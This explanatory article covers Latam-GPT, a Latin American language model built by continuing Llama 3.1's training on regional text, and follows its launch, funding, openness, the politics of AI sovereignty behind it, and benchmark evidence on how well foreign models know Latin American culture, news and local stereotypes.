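# Latam-GPT and the Latin American case for sovereign AI

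## What is Latam-GPT, and what was launched in February 2026?

Latam-GPT is a large language model for Latin America and the Caribbean that produces text in Spanish, Portuguese and English. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project, and universities, libraries, public bodies and foundations in more than a dozen countries have contributed text or labour. CENIA built the model by taking Llama 3.1 70B, which the American company Meta published in 2024, and training it further on material from the region. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, launched Latam-GPT at a ceremony on 10 February 2026 and presented it as an act of technological sovereignty. The public could not download it until the end of May.

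### Tokens, parameters and benchmarks

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which token is likely to come next, given the text before it. Tokens are words, fragments of words or symbols, which the software turns into numbers. *ILIA 2025* (2025), an index of AI in Latin America that CENIA compiles with the United Nations' economic commission for the region, includes a case study of Latam-GPT. In it, Alexandra García, who heads the project's work on data and partnerships, says partner institutions had supplied 200 billion tokens by then. At about four characters per token in Spanish, she calculates, that is about 800 billion characters, or 1.3 million books of 300 pages each.

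The model processes these tokens using its parameters, also known as weights. These are numbers, 70 billion of them in Latam-GPT, and the software calculates every answer from them. If someone asks for the capital of Peru, it performs billions of small calculations and arrives at "Lima" as the most likely continuation. Training sets the parameters. The software predicts the next token of a real text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. The model therefore stores a fact about Peru only as a faint pattern across many parameters, and only if the training text mentioned it often enough. Rare words have little effect on the parameters, and Omar Florez, who leads the pretraining of Latam-GPT, explained in a 2026 talk that Latin American names and dialect words are rare in the huge web collections on which developers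 train their models (slides in Florez's *Latam GPT* (2026)).

Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch takes a great deal of text and computing. A project with little money can instead start with a base model, which someone else has already trained on general text, and continue training it on its own material. CENIA did this with Meta's Llama. A Latam-GPT project page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has the description "built entirely in the region", which is wrong for the model CENIA eventually published because its starting parameters came from Llama.

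Researchers test what a model has learned with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for scoring and comparing models. Marcelo Mendoza, who runs this work at CENIA, described his team's method in *ILIA 2025*. They first chose reliable texts about the region, then wrote questions whose answers appeared in those texts. For example, if a text identified Mapudungun as the language of the Mapuche people, the team would ask which language the Mapuche speak.

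### Who made it, and with what money

Sources differ on what kind of organisation CENIA is. Reuters' *Latin American countries to launch own AI model in September* (2025) called it state-run. De Santos (2026), in *What is Latam-GPT*, described it as a private corporation with public funding. Buenos Aires Times' *LatAmGPT* (2025), which drew on a press release from the centre, said that several universities make it up. The last two descriptions are compatible and probably more accurate.

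Two public bodies were in the project from the beginning, according to *ILIA 2025*: Chile's Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation, and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Part of the ministry's role was to coordinate the support of other countries, according to Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), an article on the country's official promotion site.

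CENIA mostly wanted text from its partners. According to the *ILIA 2025* case study, its staff went "door to door" asking institutions for material instead of relying only on text copied from the web. Early partners included Datysoc, a Uruguayan laboratory on data and society that also advises the project on copyright; the Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina; three Mexican research centres; and the council of rectors of Chile's universities. The Data Observatory, a Chilean foundation, processed more than a billion documents. Amazon Web Services supplied cloud computing and technical help. One team gathers and cleans the data, another trains the model, and a third oversees ethics and the terms on which contributors gave their material. In TVR's report of the launch, CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, counted more than 100 collaborators, many of them volunteers.

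The first budget was small. AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) put it at 550,000 dollars, mainly from CAF and CENIA's own resources, and Rivero's *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (2026) gave the split as about 300,000 dollars from CENIA and 250,000 from CAF. *ILIA 2025* reports a much larger figure, close to 3 million dollars "mobilized", again with CENIA as the main funder. The case study does not break that sum down. It may include staff time, donated computing or other contributions that the press figure omits, but this is a guess. Cost comparisons with other models therefore depend on which figure is used. Neither figure can include the support Microsoft promised in October 2026, which TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) described as cloud computing credit valid until February 2027, not a transfer of money.

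Sources disagree on how many institutions took part. On launch day, AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America* reported over 30, while Soto, speaking at the launch, cited 65 formal alliances. Two days later, *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership, reported more than 60. The highest count, more than 75, appears in *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (LatamGPT Team, 2026), the model card, or description, that accompanies the published weights.

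| Date | Source | Institutions | Countries and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Buenos Aires Times | more than 30 | more than 60 experts |
| June 2025 | Reuters | over 30 | a dozen countries |
| 2025 | *ILIA 2025* | more than 40 | 12 countries |
| 10 February 2026 | AP | over 30 | eight countries |
| 10 February 2026 | TVR, after Soto | 65 alliances | 15 countries, over 100 collaborators |
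| 12 February 2026 | Access Partnership | more than 60 | close to 200 specialists |
| 2 March 2026 | Rivero | 33 alliances | 15 countries, over 200 collaborators |
| about 1 June 2026 | LatamGPT Team | more than 75 | data covering 20 countries |
| 30 October 2026 | TeleSemana | about 60 | 15 countries |

Some of the difference between these counts reflects growth. In 2025 García had 40 further agreements in preparation, 16 of them already under contract review. Some of it seems to come from new articles repeating old figures. The "more than 30 institutions and 60 AI specialists" that Marca Chile printed on launch day match what CENIA had told the press a year earlier. The reports also seldom make clear whether they are counting signed agreements to hand over data or bodies that lend their support. About 60 is a fair working figure for the alliance at launch.

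### From the Paris summit to the launch

Accounts differ on when the work began. AP dated the start to January 2023, but *ILIA 2025*, CENIA's own publication, gives October 2023. The later date fits better with the "two years" of development that AP mentioned in the same report.

The project became widely known in February 2025, when its backers announced it at the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international meeting of governments and companies. That week, CENIA told the press that the model would launch in the middle of the year. Valverde (2025) wrote in *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power* that the ministry and CENIA "have launched" the model, even though the same article gave June 2025 as the official launch date. The ChatGPT 3.5 in the headline is the version that OpenAI released in late 2022.

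In June, Chilean officials postponed the launch to September, Reuters reported. By the time *ILIA 2025* appeared, the team had finished a first training run and was planning a preliminary version for the end of the year. The launch took place on 10 February 2026 in the studios of the national broadcaster TVN. It opened with a reading of "El grito" by the Chilean poet Gabriela Mistral and closed with a performance by the national folk ballet. In between, Boric presented the model as the region's claim to a say in decisions about AI that others are making.

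### What people could and could not use that day

Latam-GPT had been trained by 10 February 2026, but it was not yet publicly available. AP's launch report, unlike many others, said the team would release the first version later that month. Two days after the launch ceremony, Access Partnership still listed two open questions: what licence the model would carry and whether the public could download its weights.

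Readers of other reports could easily have missed that the model was not yet available. Marca Chile's headline announced that Latin America "now has" its model, and the article described it as currently operating in Spanish and Portuguese. AFP's story called Latam-GPT an open model that programmers can adapt to their needs, but further down it correctly used the future tense, reporting Soto's assurance that the model *will* be available free of charge to companies and public institutions.

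The weights were not released in February. Featherless' *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026), the page of a company that hosts other developers' models, dates their publication to 29 May 2026, 108 days after the ceremony. Araujo's *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (2026), the first independent test of the model, dates the public announcement to 1 June, almost a year after the first release date CENIA had given.

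At the February launch, Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's executive director, told AP that the new data made the model more precise and more correct about Latin America. The public could not test this claim until the weights were released three and a half months later. Araujo, a researcher on language models, noted that the weights came without benchmark results or a technical report, so he ran his own tests.

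### Open weights and open source

The words "open source" appear in almost every report on Latam-GPT, including AP's in February 2026 and Linna's *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (2026), published in October on the European Commission's observatory for open source software. For ordinary software, the settled meaning of the term is that anyone may read, change and share the code. A language model has other parts besides code, and a developer can publish some of them and keep the rest private.

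When a developer publishes open weights, anyone may download the finished parameters under a licence, run the model on their own machines and train it further. They cannot tell from the weights which texts the developer used for training or how it selected them. Open source AI, in the stricter sense, requires the code, the weights, and enough information about the data for an outsider to study how the model came about, all of it free to use, change and share. The weights may be enough for a university in Bogotá that wants to build a tutoring program, but a researcher who wants to know why the model is weak on Paraguay also needs information about the training data.

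CENIA had promised an open-source model, but it appears to have released an open-weights one. Florez's slides list the code, training dataset and benchmarks as open source, and in *ILIA 2025* Patricia Díaz, the lawyer who heads Datysoc, named access to the datasets at each stage of the work as one of the project's great strengths. At release, CENIA had published the weights, under Meta's Llama licence, and benchmarks of Latin American knowledge. For the training corpus of about 297 billion tokens, the model card had only a placeholder, "link coming soon", and the team also promised a catalogue of the data and the technical report for later. In late July the project's main page on Hugging Face listed two models, the 70-billion-parameter one and a small text-scoring tool named Wayra. It did not list the intermediate version, which would show the effect of the regional text before the team taught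 the model to follow instructions.

### An engine for other people's products

CENIA has tried to discourage the comparison with ChatGPT that Latam-GPT's name invites. ChatGPT is a finished service, with a website and an app that use models OpenAI runs on its own computers, while Latam-GPT is only a model that others can use to build such services. Soto calls it a "base engine" on which others can build whatever car they like. Florez places it one layer below applications in a diagram of the AI industry that runs from chip design at the bottom to applications at the top.

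De Santos told Euronews readers that the model is "not an interactive chat". That is true of the product, but the version CENIA published can hold a conversation if somebody sets it up to do so, because its last stage of training used example requests and answers. Running it takes far more than a home computer. According to the model card, the weights alone take up about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the team recommends spreading them over several high-end processors. A small town hall would have to rent the capacity or find a company that hosts the model.

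The intended users are therefore developers, firms and public bodies. Digevo, a Chilean company, told AFP at the launch that it would use Latam-GPT in customer-service programs for airlines and shops, where callers use local slang. *ILIA 2025* mentions 15 projects in a Chilean programme for municipalities that draw on the model "directly or indirectly", but that wording is vague. Soto gave the example of a hospital with trouble managing its supplies. The model card is more cautious than the speeches were. In it, the team lists health, education and justice among the fields in which nobody should use Latam-GPT without additional controls, and leaves those controls to whoever builds the application.

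## What did Boric mean by "at the table, not on the menu"?

At the launch, Boric said that Latam-GPT was making the region "an active and sovereign player in the economy of the future", then added, in AFP's English version, "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu." According to a report by the Italian agency ANSA in La Nación's *Chile*, he led up to that line by discussing the Puerto Rican singer Bad Bunny's Super Bowl performance two days earlier, which he called a geopolitical act. Donald Trump had spoken of updating the Monroe doctrine, the nineteenth-century US policy that Boric summed up as "America for the Americans". Boric understood Bad Bunny to be answering that everyone who lives on the continent is American. He then argued that such cultural statements also need to be expressed in language, and that AI now shapes language whether people like it or not.

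Sovereignty in this speech was therefore cultural first and technical second, and the country Boric had in mind was the United States. In a passage that Rivero quotes, he said some people might think a Latin American language generator is a matter for nerds, but "here we're defending our identity and our right to exist". He also promised wider understanding of how AI works, more scientific specialisation and new research networks. Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) reports that he added that the region could develop its own "critical and forward-looking perspective" on the technology. Marca Chile's version of the passage includes "better infrastructure" but omits the critical perspective. All these accounts are excerpts, so a single word is weak evidence of what he meant.

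Aldo Valle, the science minister, described the danger more starkly than Boric did. He told AFP that Latin America "cannot simply be a passive user or recipient" of AI systems, because it could lose a significant part of its traditions. Soto made a more practical argument in a Wired interview that Rivero quotes. He said that the large models, however powerful, cannot cover everything that matters in the region, and that Latin Americans should not wait for foreign companies to find time to ask what they need.

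### The saying before Boric

The Dictionary of Modern Proverbs traces the proverb to 1993, when the magazine Middle East Insight published a commentary on a possible accord between Syria and Israel titled "Lebanon— At the Table or on the Menu?". O'Toole (2020), in *Modern Proverb*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reported finding nothing earlier after a new search. The phrase suited Lebanon, a small country that might have to live with the result of negotiations between two stronger neighbours.

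Powerful countries that already have a seat at the table have used the line too. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, used it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 when asked whether rivalry with China was making alliances harder to maintain. Zhao reports in *Amid US-China rivalry, Washington takes aim at allies who avoid choosing sides* that experts took it as a call for solidarity among US allies. A Chinese tabloid complained of a "zero-sum game mentality".

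On 20 January 2026, three weeks before Boric's speech, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned middle powers that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu" (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*). Middle powers are countries with some weight in the world but not enough to dictate terms, and Carney urged them to join forces. He argued that great powers can act alone because they have the market size, military capacity and leverage, while a middle power that negotiates alone with a great power does so from weakness and competes with other middle powers to be the most accommodating. He called this "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". He proposed that middle powers share the cost of independence, since investing together is cheaper than each country building its own fortress. He said Canada was also working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have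 to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres.

Boric may have taken the line from Carney, though the published accounts of Boric's speech do not mention him. Carney's argument would suit Latam-GPT, because 15 countries supporting one model is the kind of pooling he recommended. The argument was not yet a common position in Latin America. Foreign Policy's *Why Latin America Has Been Demure in Davos* (2026) described the region's reaction to the Davos debates as muted. Chile is also a weaker middle power than Canada. Carney could point to energy, large pension funds and "immense fiscal capacity", while Latam-GPT started with about half a million dollars.

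Boric also changed the logic of the saying. Blinken and Carney used it to warn that whoever is absent from the table ends up on the menu, while Boric presented the seat as already won. The linguist Laurence Horn groups the saying with others that allow no middle position, such as "If you're not part of the solution, you're part of the problem" (Horn (2014), in *Modern Proverb*). But the warning covers only the absent and does not imply that a country with a seat is safe. Boric did not name the table, at least in the published accounts, and it could be a summit, a market or a body that sets technical standards. His version also leaves out the case Carney described in his remark about performing sovereignty, in which a country sits at the table and accepts what the others offer.

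### Five claims under one word

Speakers at the launch and people in the project used the word "sovereignty" to cover five claims, any of which could be true even if the others were false.

One meaning concerns accurate representation. Boric's example was the siege of Calais, an episode of the Hundred Years' War. Models have plenty of text about it to train on, but much less about the siege of Chillán, from Chile's war of independence, as de Santos reported. Valle wanted to stop depictions of Latin America from always "looking the same", and AFP gave the example of ChatGPT portraying a typical Chilean man in a poncho with the Andes behind him. Benchmarks can show whether this gap exists and how large it is. If it does exist, a foreign company could close it by buying better data, and the region would then have good answers about Chillán without owning or controlling anything.

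Soto also told Wired that Latin American academics have few chances to work deeply with large models, and compared them to people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. On this view, the project could succeed even if few people used the model, as long as its builders learned how to build the next one.

A separate concern is that a supplier could refuse service. At the ceremony, an executive of CAF, the development bank, spoke of leaving technological dependence behind, according to TVR. On a slide in his 2026 talk in Lima, Florez asked who decides what gets fine-tuned, censored, priced out or deprecated (withdrawn in favour of a newer model). These decisions can cause problems even when the supplier isn't hostile. If a ministry builds its benefits helpline on a rented model and the owner retires that version, the ministry has to test everything again on the replacement,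 on the owner's timetable. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) called the problem "reduced policy control".

The project's supporters also want the region to keep a share of the income from AI and have a say in the rules. Durán told AP that nobody can regulate what they do not understand, so building a model helps a country write laws. That is plausible for domestic laws, but Boric's phrase suggests rules that other countries write, and influencing those takes leverage as well as understanding. Chile could own a good model and still not be consulted, while foreign companies' interest in a country's customers or minerals might get it a hearing even without a model.

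### Who keeps the gains?

Florez made the argument about income most directly. According to his slides, by 2030 AI will write most code and contracts and do most knowledge work, and whoever owns the models "captures the productivity surplus" while the rest of the world rents it. Governments in the region have taken up the same concern. In December 2026, a ministerial conference of the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America aimed for the region to stop merely using AI and start keeping the value it generates, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026).

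Even if Florez is right about 2030, his conclusion depends on competition, because a model's owner captures the surplus only if it has market power. Suppose a law office in Lima uses a model that cuts the staff cost of a contract from 500 dollars to 100, saving 400. If only one company sells a model good enough for the job, it can charge almost the whole 400, and the office is in the position Florez describes. If five companies sell equally good models, they undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the model, perhaps a few dollars. The office or its clients then keep nearly all of the saving, even though the model's owner is still abroad.

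CENIA gives Latam-GPT's weights away, so it collects no rent from them. A free model can still limit the price of others, because an office that can run Latam-GPT for ten dollars has no reason to pay 300 for something only slightly better. But this works only if the free model does the job well enough, and other open-weight models, including the Llama model CENIA started from, already have the same effect. Florez's argument holds up better for the AI industry itself, whose wages, profits and taxes arise mostly where companies build models, run data centres and sell applications. A Latin American firm that sells a service based on Latam-GPT keeps some of that income in the region, though it would also do so with a service based on someone else's free model.

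### What counts as sovereign AI?

Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) formally defines AI sovereignty as a country's or region's ability "to control its AI systems" in keeping with its strategic interests, laws and ethics, cultural priorities and security needs. The definition is broad enough to cover all five claims, and it leaves open how much control is enough. *¿Puede Chile aumentar su productividad sin construir soberanía en IA?* (2026), a column in the Chilean newspaper El Mostrador, sets a lower standard. It treats sovereignty as a matter of the capacity to decide, not of making everything in Chile or competing with the leading models. Carney, speaking of states in general, said that sovereignty would increasingly rest on "the ability to withstand pressure".

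The last two suggest a practical test of what happens when a foreign supplier refuses to cooperate. Sovereign AI, in this sense, is AI that a country or region can build, run and govern without the consent of foreign suppliers. No country passes completely, since even American developers depend on chips made in Taiwan. Sovereignty is a matter of degree, and a project can have a lot of it in one respect and almost none in another.

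Some critics accept the goal but doubt that Latam-GPT meets it. Manuel Reyes, an engineering academic at Chile's Universidad Andrés Bello, called the model a valuable step in La Tercera's *Latam-GPT* but pointed out that it still depends on outside infrastructure. IntelliNews raised the same doubt about its use of a commercial cloud. Rivero described a "sovereignty paradox" in which the slogan works in politics, but the largest companies have most of the advantages in the AI market and could adapt their own products to Latin America at little cost.

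Another difficulty is that a government may control a model that serves part of its own population badly. A speaker of Mapudungun may not feel that a Spanish-language model from Santiago is much more their own than one from California. Brookings warned that Latam-GPT faces the same problem as global models in involving indigenous peoples, migrants and other marginalised groups in checking its answers. CENIA's general manager expected that representing the region's full diversity would take at least a decade.

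Florez placed Latam-GPT one layer below applications in a diagram that omits texts, money and law. A supplier or funder can stop a project through any of these, so it helps to separate six layers when checking for dependence.

| Layer | What it includes | How the region could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Texts for training, and permission to use them | An archive or publisher withdraws its permission |
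| Model weights | The trained parameters and their licence | The developer stops publishing new versions or forbids some uses |
| Computing | Chips, data centres and electricity | A cloud company closes an account, or a government blocks chip exports |
| Money | Funds for staff, training and upkeep | A funder does not renew its support |
| People | Those who can train, test and repair a model | Employers abroad hire them |
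| Rules | The laws, contracts and standards that govern the model | A foreign court or regulator decides a dispute |

These losses take effect at different speeds. Weights that CENIA has already downloaded will keep working even if Meta never publishes another model, though they will slowly go out of date. Rented computing stops when the contract ends. If a team leaves, the model may run for years before anyone notices that nobody can improve it. Dependence in each layer is therefore roughly a matter of how long the project could continue after a refusal and what a replacement would cost.

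### The argument step by step

The case for Latam-GPT below is a rough reconstruction from the speeches, Florez's slides and Carney's reasoning about middle powers, because nobody at the launch set it out as a formal argument.

1. AI will do a large share of the office work, public administration and teaching in Latin America. Surveys of use bear on this, and so do measurements of the time that AI saves in the region's own offices and schools.
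2. Foreign companies own the models that will do this work, and they can represent the region badly, refuse service, raise prices or change their terms without its consent. Benchmarks can test the point about representation. For the rest, the evidence lies in contracts, licences, export rules and past cases in which suppliers withdrew a service.
3. Competition between those companies will not protect the region by itself. This premise would look weak if prices kept falling and customers could easily switch from one model to another. It would look strong if a few suppliers pulled far ahead, or if one government could cut off several of them at once.
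4. Latin American countries can reduce their dependence together, and few of them could do it alone. Switzerland counts against the second half, since Brookings gives it as an example of a single country that trained its own model, with sustained public money and strong institutions. Against the first half, Rivero recalls the fibre-optic network that the South American bloc UNASUR announced in 2009 to avoid routing internet traffic through the United States. The bloc's members never built it.
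5. A shared model reduces this dependence more than the same money would if governments spent it on data, computing, training for researchers or the adaptation of existing models. The evidence here has to be comparative: what each option costs, who uses the result, and which of the six layers it changes.

The conclusion is that Latin American governments should build and maintain a shared model.

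Most of the disagreement about Latam-GPT concerns the fifth premise, and the answer may differ from one claim to another. Building a model can develop its builders' skills even if few people use it. But protection from refusal and high prices requires a model good enough to take over when a foreign one becomes unavailable or too expensive. Alejandro Barros, an industrial engineering professor at the University of Chile, told AFP that with such a small budget Latam-GPT had "no chance" of competing with the major models. According to Marca Chile, Soto says the project was never intended to compete with them. That reply is fair if the goal is skill or better representation, but weaker if the goal is safety from a supplier's refusal or a share of the income, since both depend on Latam-GPT being able to replace a foreign model in at least some jobs.

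## How well do US and Chinese models know Latin America?

The case for Latam-GPT depends partly on the claim that foreign models represent the region badly. Durán repeated it in a July 2026 interview with Bove (2026) in *Inteligencia artificial* about why AI models make more mistakes on Latin America. Tests support a modest version of the claim. The better models correctly answer more than 80 per cent of questions on Latin American culture, but do even better on Spain. They also have weaknesses with local news and local prejudices that a test in English would miss.

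### Little text, and fewer names

At the launch, Soto gave the usual explanation that foreign models include Latin American data, but only in "a fairly small proportion" (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). He did not give a percentage. The project's lowest figure is 2 to 3 per cent of training text for Spanish and Portuguese together, and its highest is about 4 per cent for Spanish plus 2 per cent for Portuguese. These are rough estimates, since the largest AI companies seldom publish the mix of languages they train on.

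Even 3 per cent of a training set can be a lot of text. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, it is 300 billion, about as much as Latam-GPT's whole regional corpus. That is enough for a model to learn fluent Spanish. Facts about the region are harder to learn, because the Spanish text also covers Spain and the rest of the world. A model will have seen far more mentions of paella than of the memela, a traditional dish from the Mexican state of Puebla. The web also skews towards the United States and Europe, which account for more than 78 per cent of registered internet domains, according to *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026).

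Ordinary Spanish benchmarks tend to hide the problem because developers often translate them from English. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking of models for Spanish and the other official languages of Spain, warns that even a careful human translation can fail to represent the culture of the language's speakers. A model could pass a translated exam on American history even if it could not identify Julio Cortázar. Only 1.6 per cent of the culturally relevant content in Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam, concerns Latin America, according to *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026).

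### LatamQA: the same language on two continents

Karmim's team published its own benchmark, LatamQA, in March 2026. Most of the nine authors work at Chilean universities or at Inria, the French computing institute, and two have posts at CENIA.

The researchers started from Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile" and collected the articles in each category and its subcategories. A sociologist removed irrelevant branches, such as lists of everyone who had attended a particular school, which left 154,000 articles. The team labelled 500 articles by hand and used them to train a classifier to separate articles about culture from others, such as lists of a football club's transfers. Finally, a language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote multiple-choice questions from the selected articles, including the right and wrong answers. One question is which Mexican state the memela comes from, and another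 is what a *machi* does in Mapuche culture (she is a healer with religious duties). The researchers checked 100 answers against the articles and found none that were made up.

The result is 23,499 multiple-choice questions on 20 countries, although the paper's abstract gives a total of more than 26,000. The team also used a similar process to make questions about Spain, so it could compare a model's knowledge of Spain and Latin America in the same language.

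| Model | Developer's country | Spanish-speaking Latin America, % correct | Brazil, in Portuguese, % correct | Spain, % correct | Latin America behind Spain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-large | France | 85.4 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-medium | France | 83.9 | 82.6 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-small | France | 78.5 | 77.0 | 84.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | US | 81.5 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 6.5 |
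| Llama 3.1 8B | US | 69.2 | 65.9 | 76.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 | China | 75.8 | 70.8 | 83.7 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 71.6 | 69.6 | 81.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | China | 68.8 | 65.1 | 79.1 | 10.3 |

All eight models did worse on Latin America, typically by six or seven points. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, gave 18.5 wrong answers in a hundred instead of 12, about 50% more. Few users of Mistral-large would notice the difference. The three Chinese models have the widest gaps and the French ones the narrowest, though eight models are too few to draw conclusions about countries. Karmim and colleagues also tested PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, which did no better than the stronger general models. Their table lists Latam-GPT but gives no results for it.

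This gap must come from which places the Spanish training text covers, and how often. The small share of Spanish in training text cannot explain it, since both sets of questions are in Spanish. The number of speakers cannot explain it either, since Spain has fewer than a tenth of the world's roughly 600 million Spanish speakers.

Some of the gap could arise because the Spanish set has different questions, which may be easier. But GPT-4.1-mini narrowly beat Mistral-large on Spain and trailed it by almost four points on Latin America. A difference in difficulty alone would be unlikely to reverse their order, so at least some models do know the two regions unevenly.

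Multiple choice probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Assuming four options per question, a model that knew nothing would still score about 25 per cent. Grandury and colleagues correct for this in their ranking by subtracting the guessing score and dividing by what remains:

corrected score = (score − 25) / (100 − 25)

GPT-4.1-mini's scores then fall to about 75 per cent for Latin America and 84 for Spain, and the gap widens from 6.5 points to 8.7. Recognising the right name in a list is also easier than recalling it, and some of the wrong options may be easy to rule out because the same model wrote them all. LatamQA's source is Wikipedia, which developers commonly train on, so it tests the part of the region's culture that models are most likely to have read about and excludes topics without an article, such as a village festival nobody has written up there.

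### Short answers and newer models

In one part of its test, *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) asked models about everyday matters, such as when people in a country usually have dinner, without giving them answers to choose from. It collected answers from at least five local people for each newly added country, and a model's answer counted only if it matched one of theirs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 53.2 per cent on Ecuador in Spanish and 78.6 per cent on France in French.

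That 25-point gap is far larger than any in LatamQA, but much of it may come from wording. When the researchers asked for answers in English, Ecuador rose to 61.2 and France fell to 67.4, leaving a gap of about six points. GPT-4.1 might know what Ecuadorian children eat at school but use the Mexican or Spanish word for it, which the strict scoring would mark as wrong. It also didn't do well on every rich European country, scoring only 61.6 on Sweden in Swedish. The top-ranked team in the competition reached 69.8 on Ecuador in Spanish, so a better system can score much higher than GPT-4.1 did with a simple prompt.

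These models are old by the standards of December 2026. LatamQA gives some reason to expect a smaller gap in their successors, because Mistral's gap shrinks from 5.8 points in its small model to 2.2 in its large one. If that pattern holds, commercial progress will close much of the gap on well-documented facts without any Latin American model.

There is little direct evidence on newer models. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on local culture in 13 languages, but not in Spanish or Portuguese. Their design is still useful because it separates weak command of a language from missing knowledge. They asked each question in both English and the local language, and used questions with no local content as a baseline. They estimated a model's ability in each case with a formula in which the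 chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty.

On the neutral questions, English had an average advantage of 0.79 on this scale, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of a right answer to about 69 per cent. After the researchers corrected for this advantage, the local language gave better access to local knowledge in 98 per cent of model-language combinations. French, like Spanish, has plenty of text online, and models on average did better on French culture in French than in English even without the correction. In LatamQA, too, every model did better on Spanish-speaking Latin America in Spanish than in English. Zhang and colleagues also found that the local-language advantage was larger in models from the region, such as Emirati models in Arabic. This is encouraging for regional training in general, but it doesn't show whether Latam-GPT's training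 worked.

### Whose news?

A chatbot that searches the web before answering depends less on its training and more on the pages it finds. Kerche and colleagues studied those pages in November 2026. They took 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries, had GPT-4o mini turn each headline into a question, and sent the questions to three search engines and four models with web search. They also varied the language and the user's apparent location, for 49,207 requests in total.

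For people asking in their own language from their own country, search engines already returned mostly foreign outlets. Only 41.3 per cent of the news sources were domestic. All four models returned a smaller share:

| Model | Difference from the average search engine, percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 |

Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where domestic outlets averaged more than half of the sources on every system. Countries with more registered websites generally had higher domestic shares. Google returned the smallest domestic share of the three search engines. GPT-4o mini's share was lower still, but the difference was not statistically significant when compared with Google alone.

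The paper also reports that models draw on a narrower range of outlets, but this is only partly true for local users. The researchers measured how often two answers relied on the same outlet and converted the result into an "effective number" of outlets. For local users asking about their own country, that number was 16 for GPT-4o mini, 18 for Perplexity, 24 for Google, 29 for Claude, 42 for Grok and 54 for Bing. A Chilean who switched from Google to Grok would therefore probably see more variety.

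Some of the events are odd choices. One sample question filed under Mexico is about a weekend's entertainment in the Quad Cities, in the American Midwest. Another is about a US plan to strip Venezuelan migrants of legal protection, and American newspapers are an obvious source for that. Such questions may make the domestic share look low everywhere, but they matter less for the comparison between models and search engines because every system received the same questions. Local newspapers can also be wrong about local events, and the study did not check whether the answers were correct.

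A regional model would not solve this problem by itself. Models usually search the web through existing search engines, so Latam-GPT would use the same pages unless someone built it a different index or changed how it chose among the results.

### Stereotypes that American testers miss

*SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 4,156 prompts in Spanish about race, gender, class and migration. Many use sayings common in the region. One prompt introduces a Black player and a white player with a saying about laziness, and the model must choose which player the saying fits or answer that there is not enough information. In the ambiguous version, the correct answer is that there is not enough information. A second version adds facts that determine the answer.

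The clearest result is bias against migrants. On a bias scale where zero is ideal, GPT-4o mini scored no higher than 0.07 for gender, race and class on ambiguous prompts, but 0.51 for xenophobia. On the same kind of prompts, the xenophobia scores were 0.43 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.29 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.99 for the small Llama 3.1 model. (The captions of the paper's two main tables seem to be swapped; the appendix shows which scores belong to the ambiguous prompts.) Robles and colleagues took the xenophobic prompts from social media posts about migrants in Latin America, where a typical target is a Venezuelan in Colombia or Peru. They suggest that developers have trained their models to avoid American stereotypes and that this training transfers poorly. The results fit that explanation well, but the test cannot confirm it.

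The bias score itself exaggerates the prejudice, because it combines two different faults:

bias score = √[(1 − accuracy)² + (T − O)²]

Here T is the share of answers that wrongly go against the disadvantaged group, and O is the share that wrongly go against the other group. The small Llama model's overall score on ambiguous prompts was 0.69. Nearly all of that comes from guessing, since the model picked one of the two groups without evidence 68 per cent of the time, when it should have declined to answer. The guesses were also slanted, with about 41 per cent of all its answers going against the disadvantaged group and 27 per cent against the other.

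Evidence that models are more prejudiced in Spanish than in English is mixed. On identical ambiguous prompts, the small Llama model did worse in Spanish, scoring 0.57 compared with 0.37 in English, while GPT-4o mini did slightly better in Spanish. When the prompt contained the facts needed to answer, all six models did better in Spanish. The weakness therefore seems to lie more in particular local prejudices than in the language.

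### The man in the poncho

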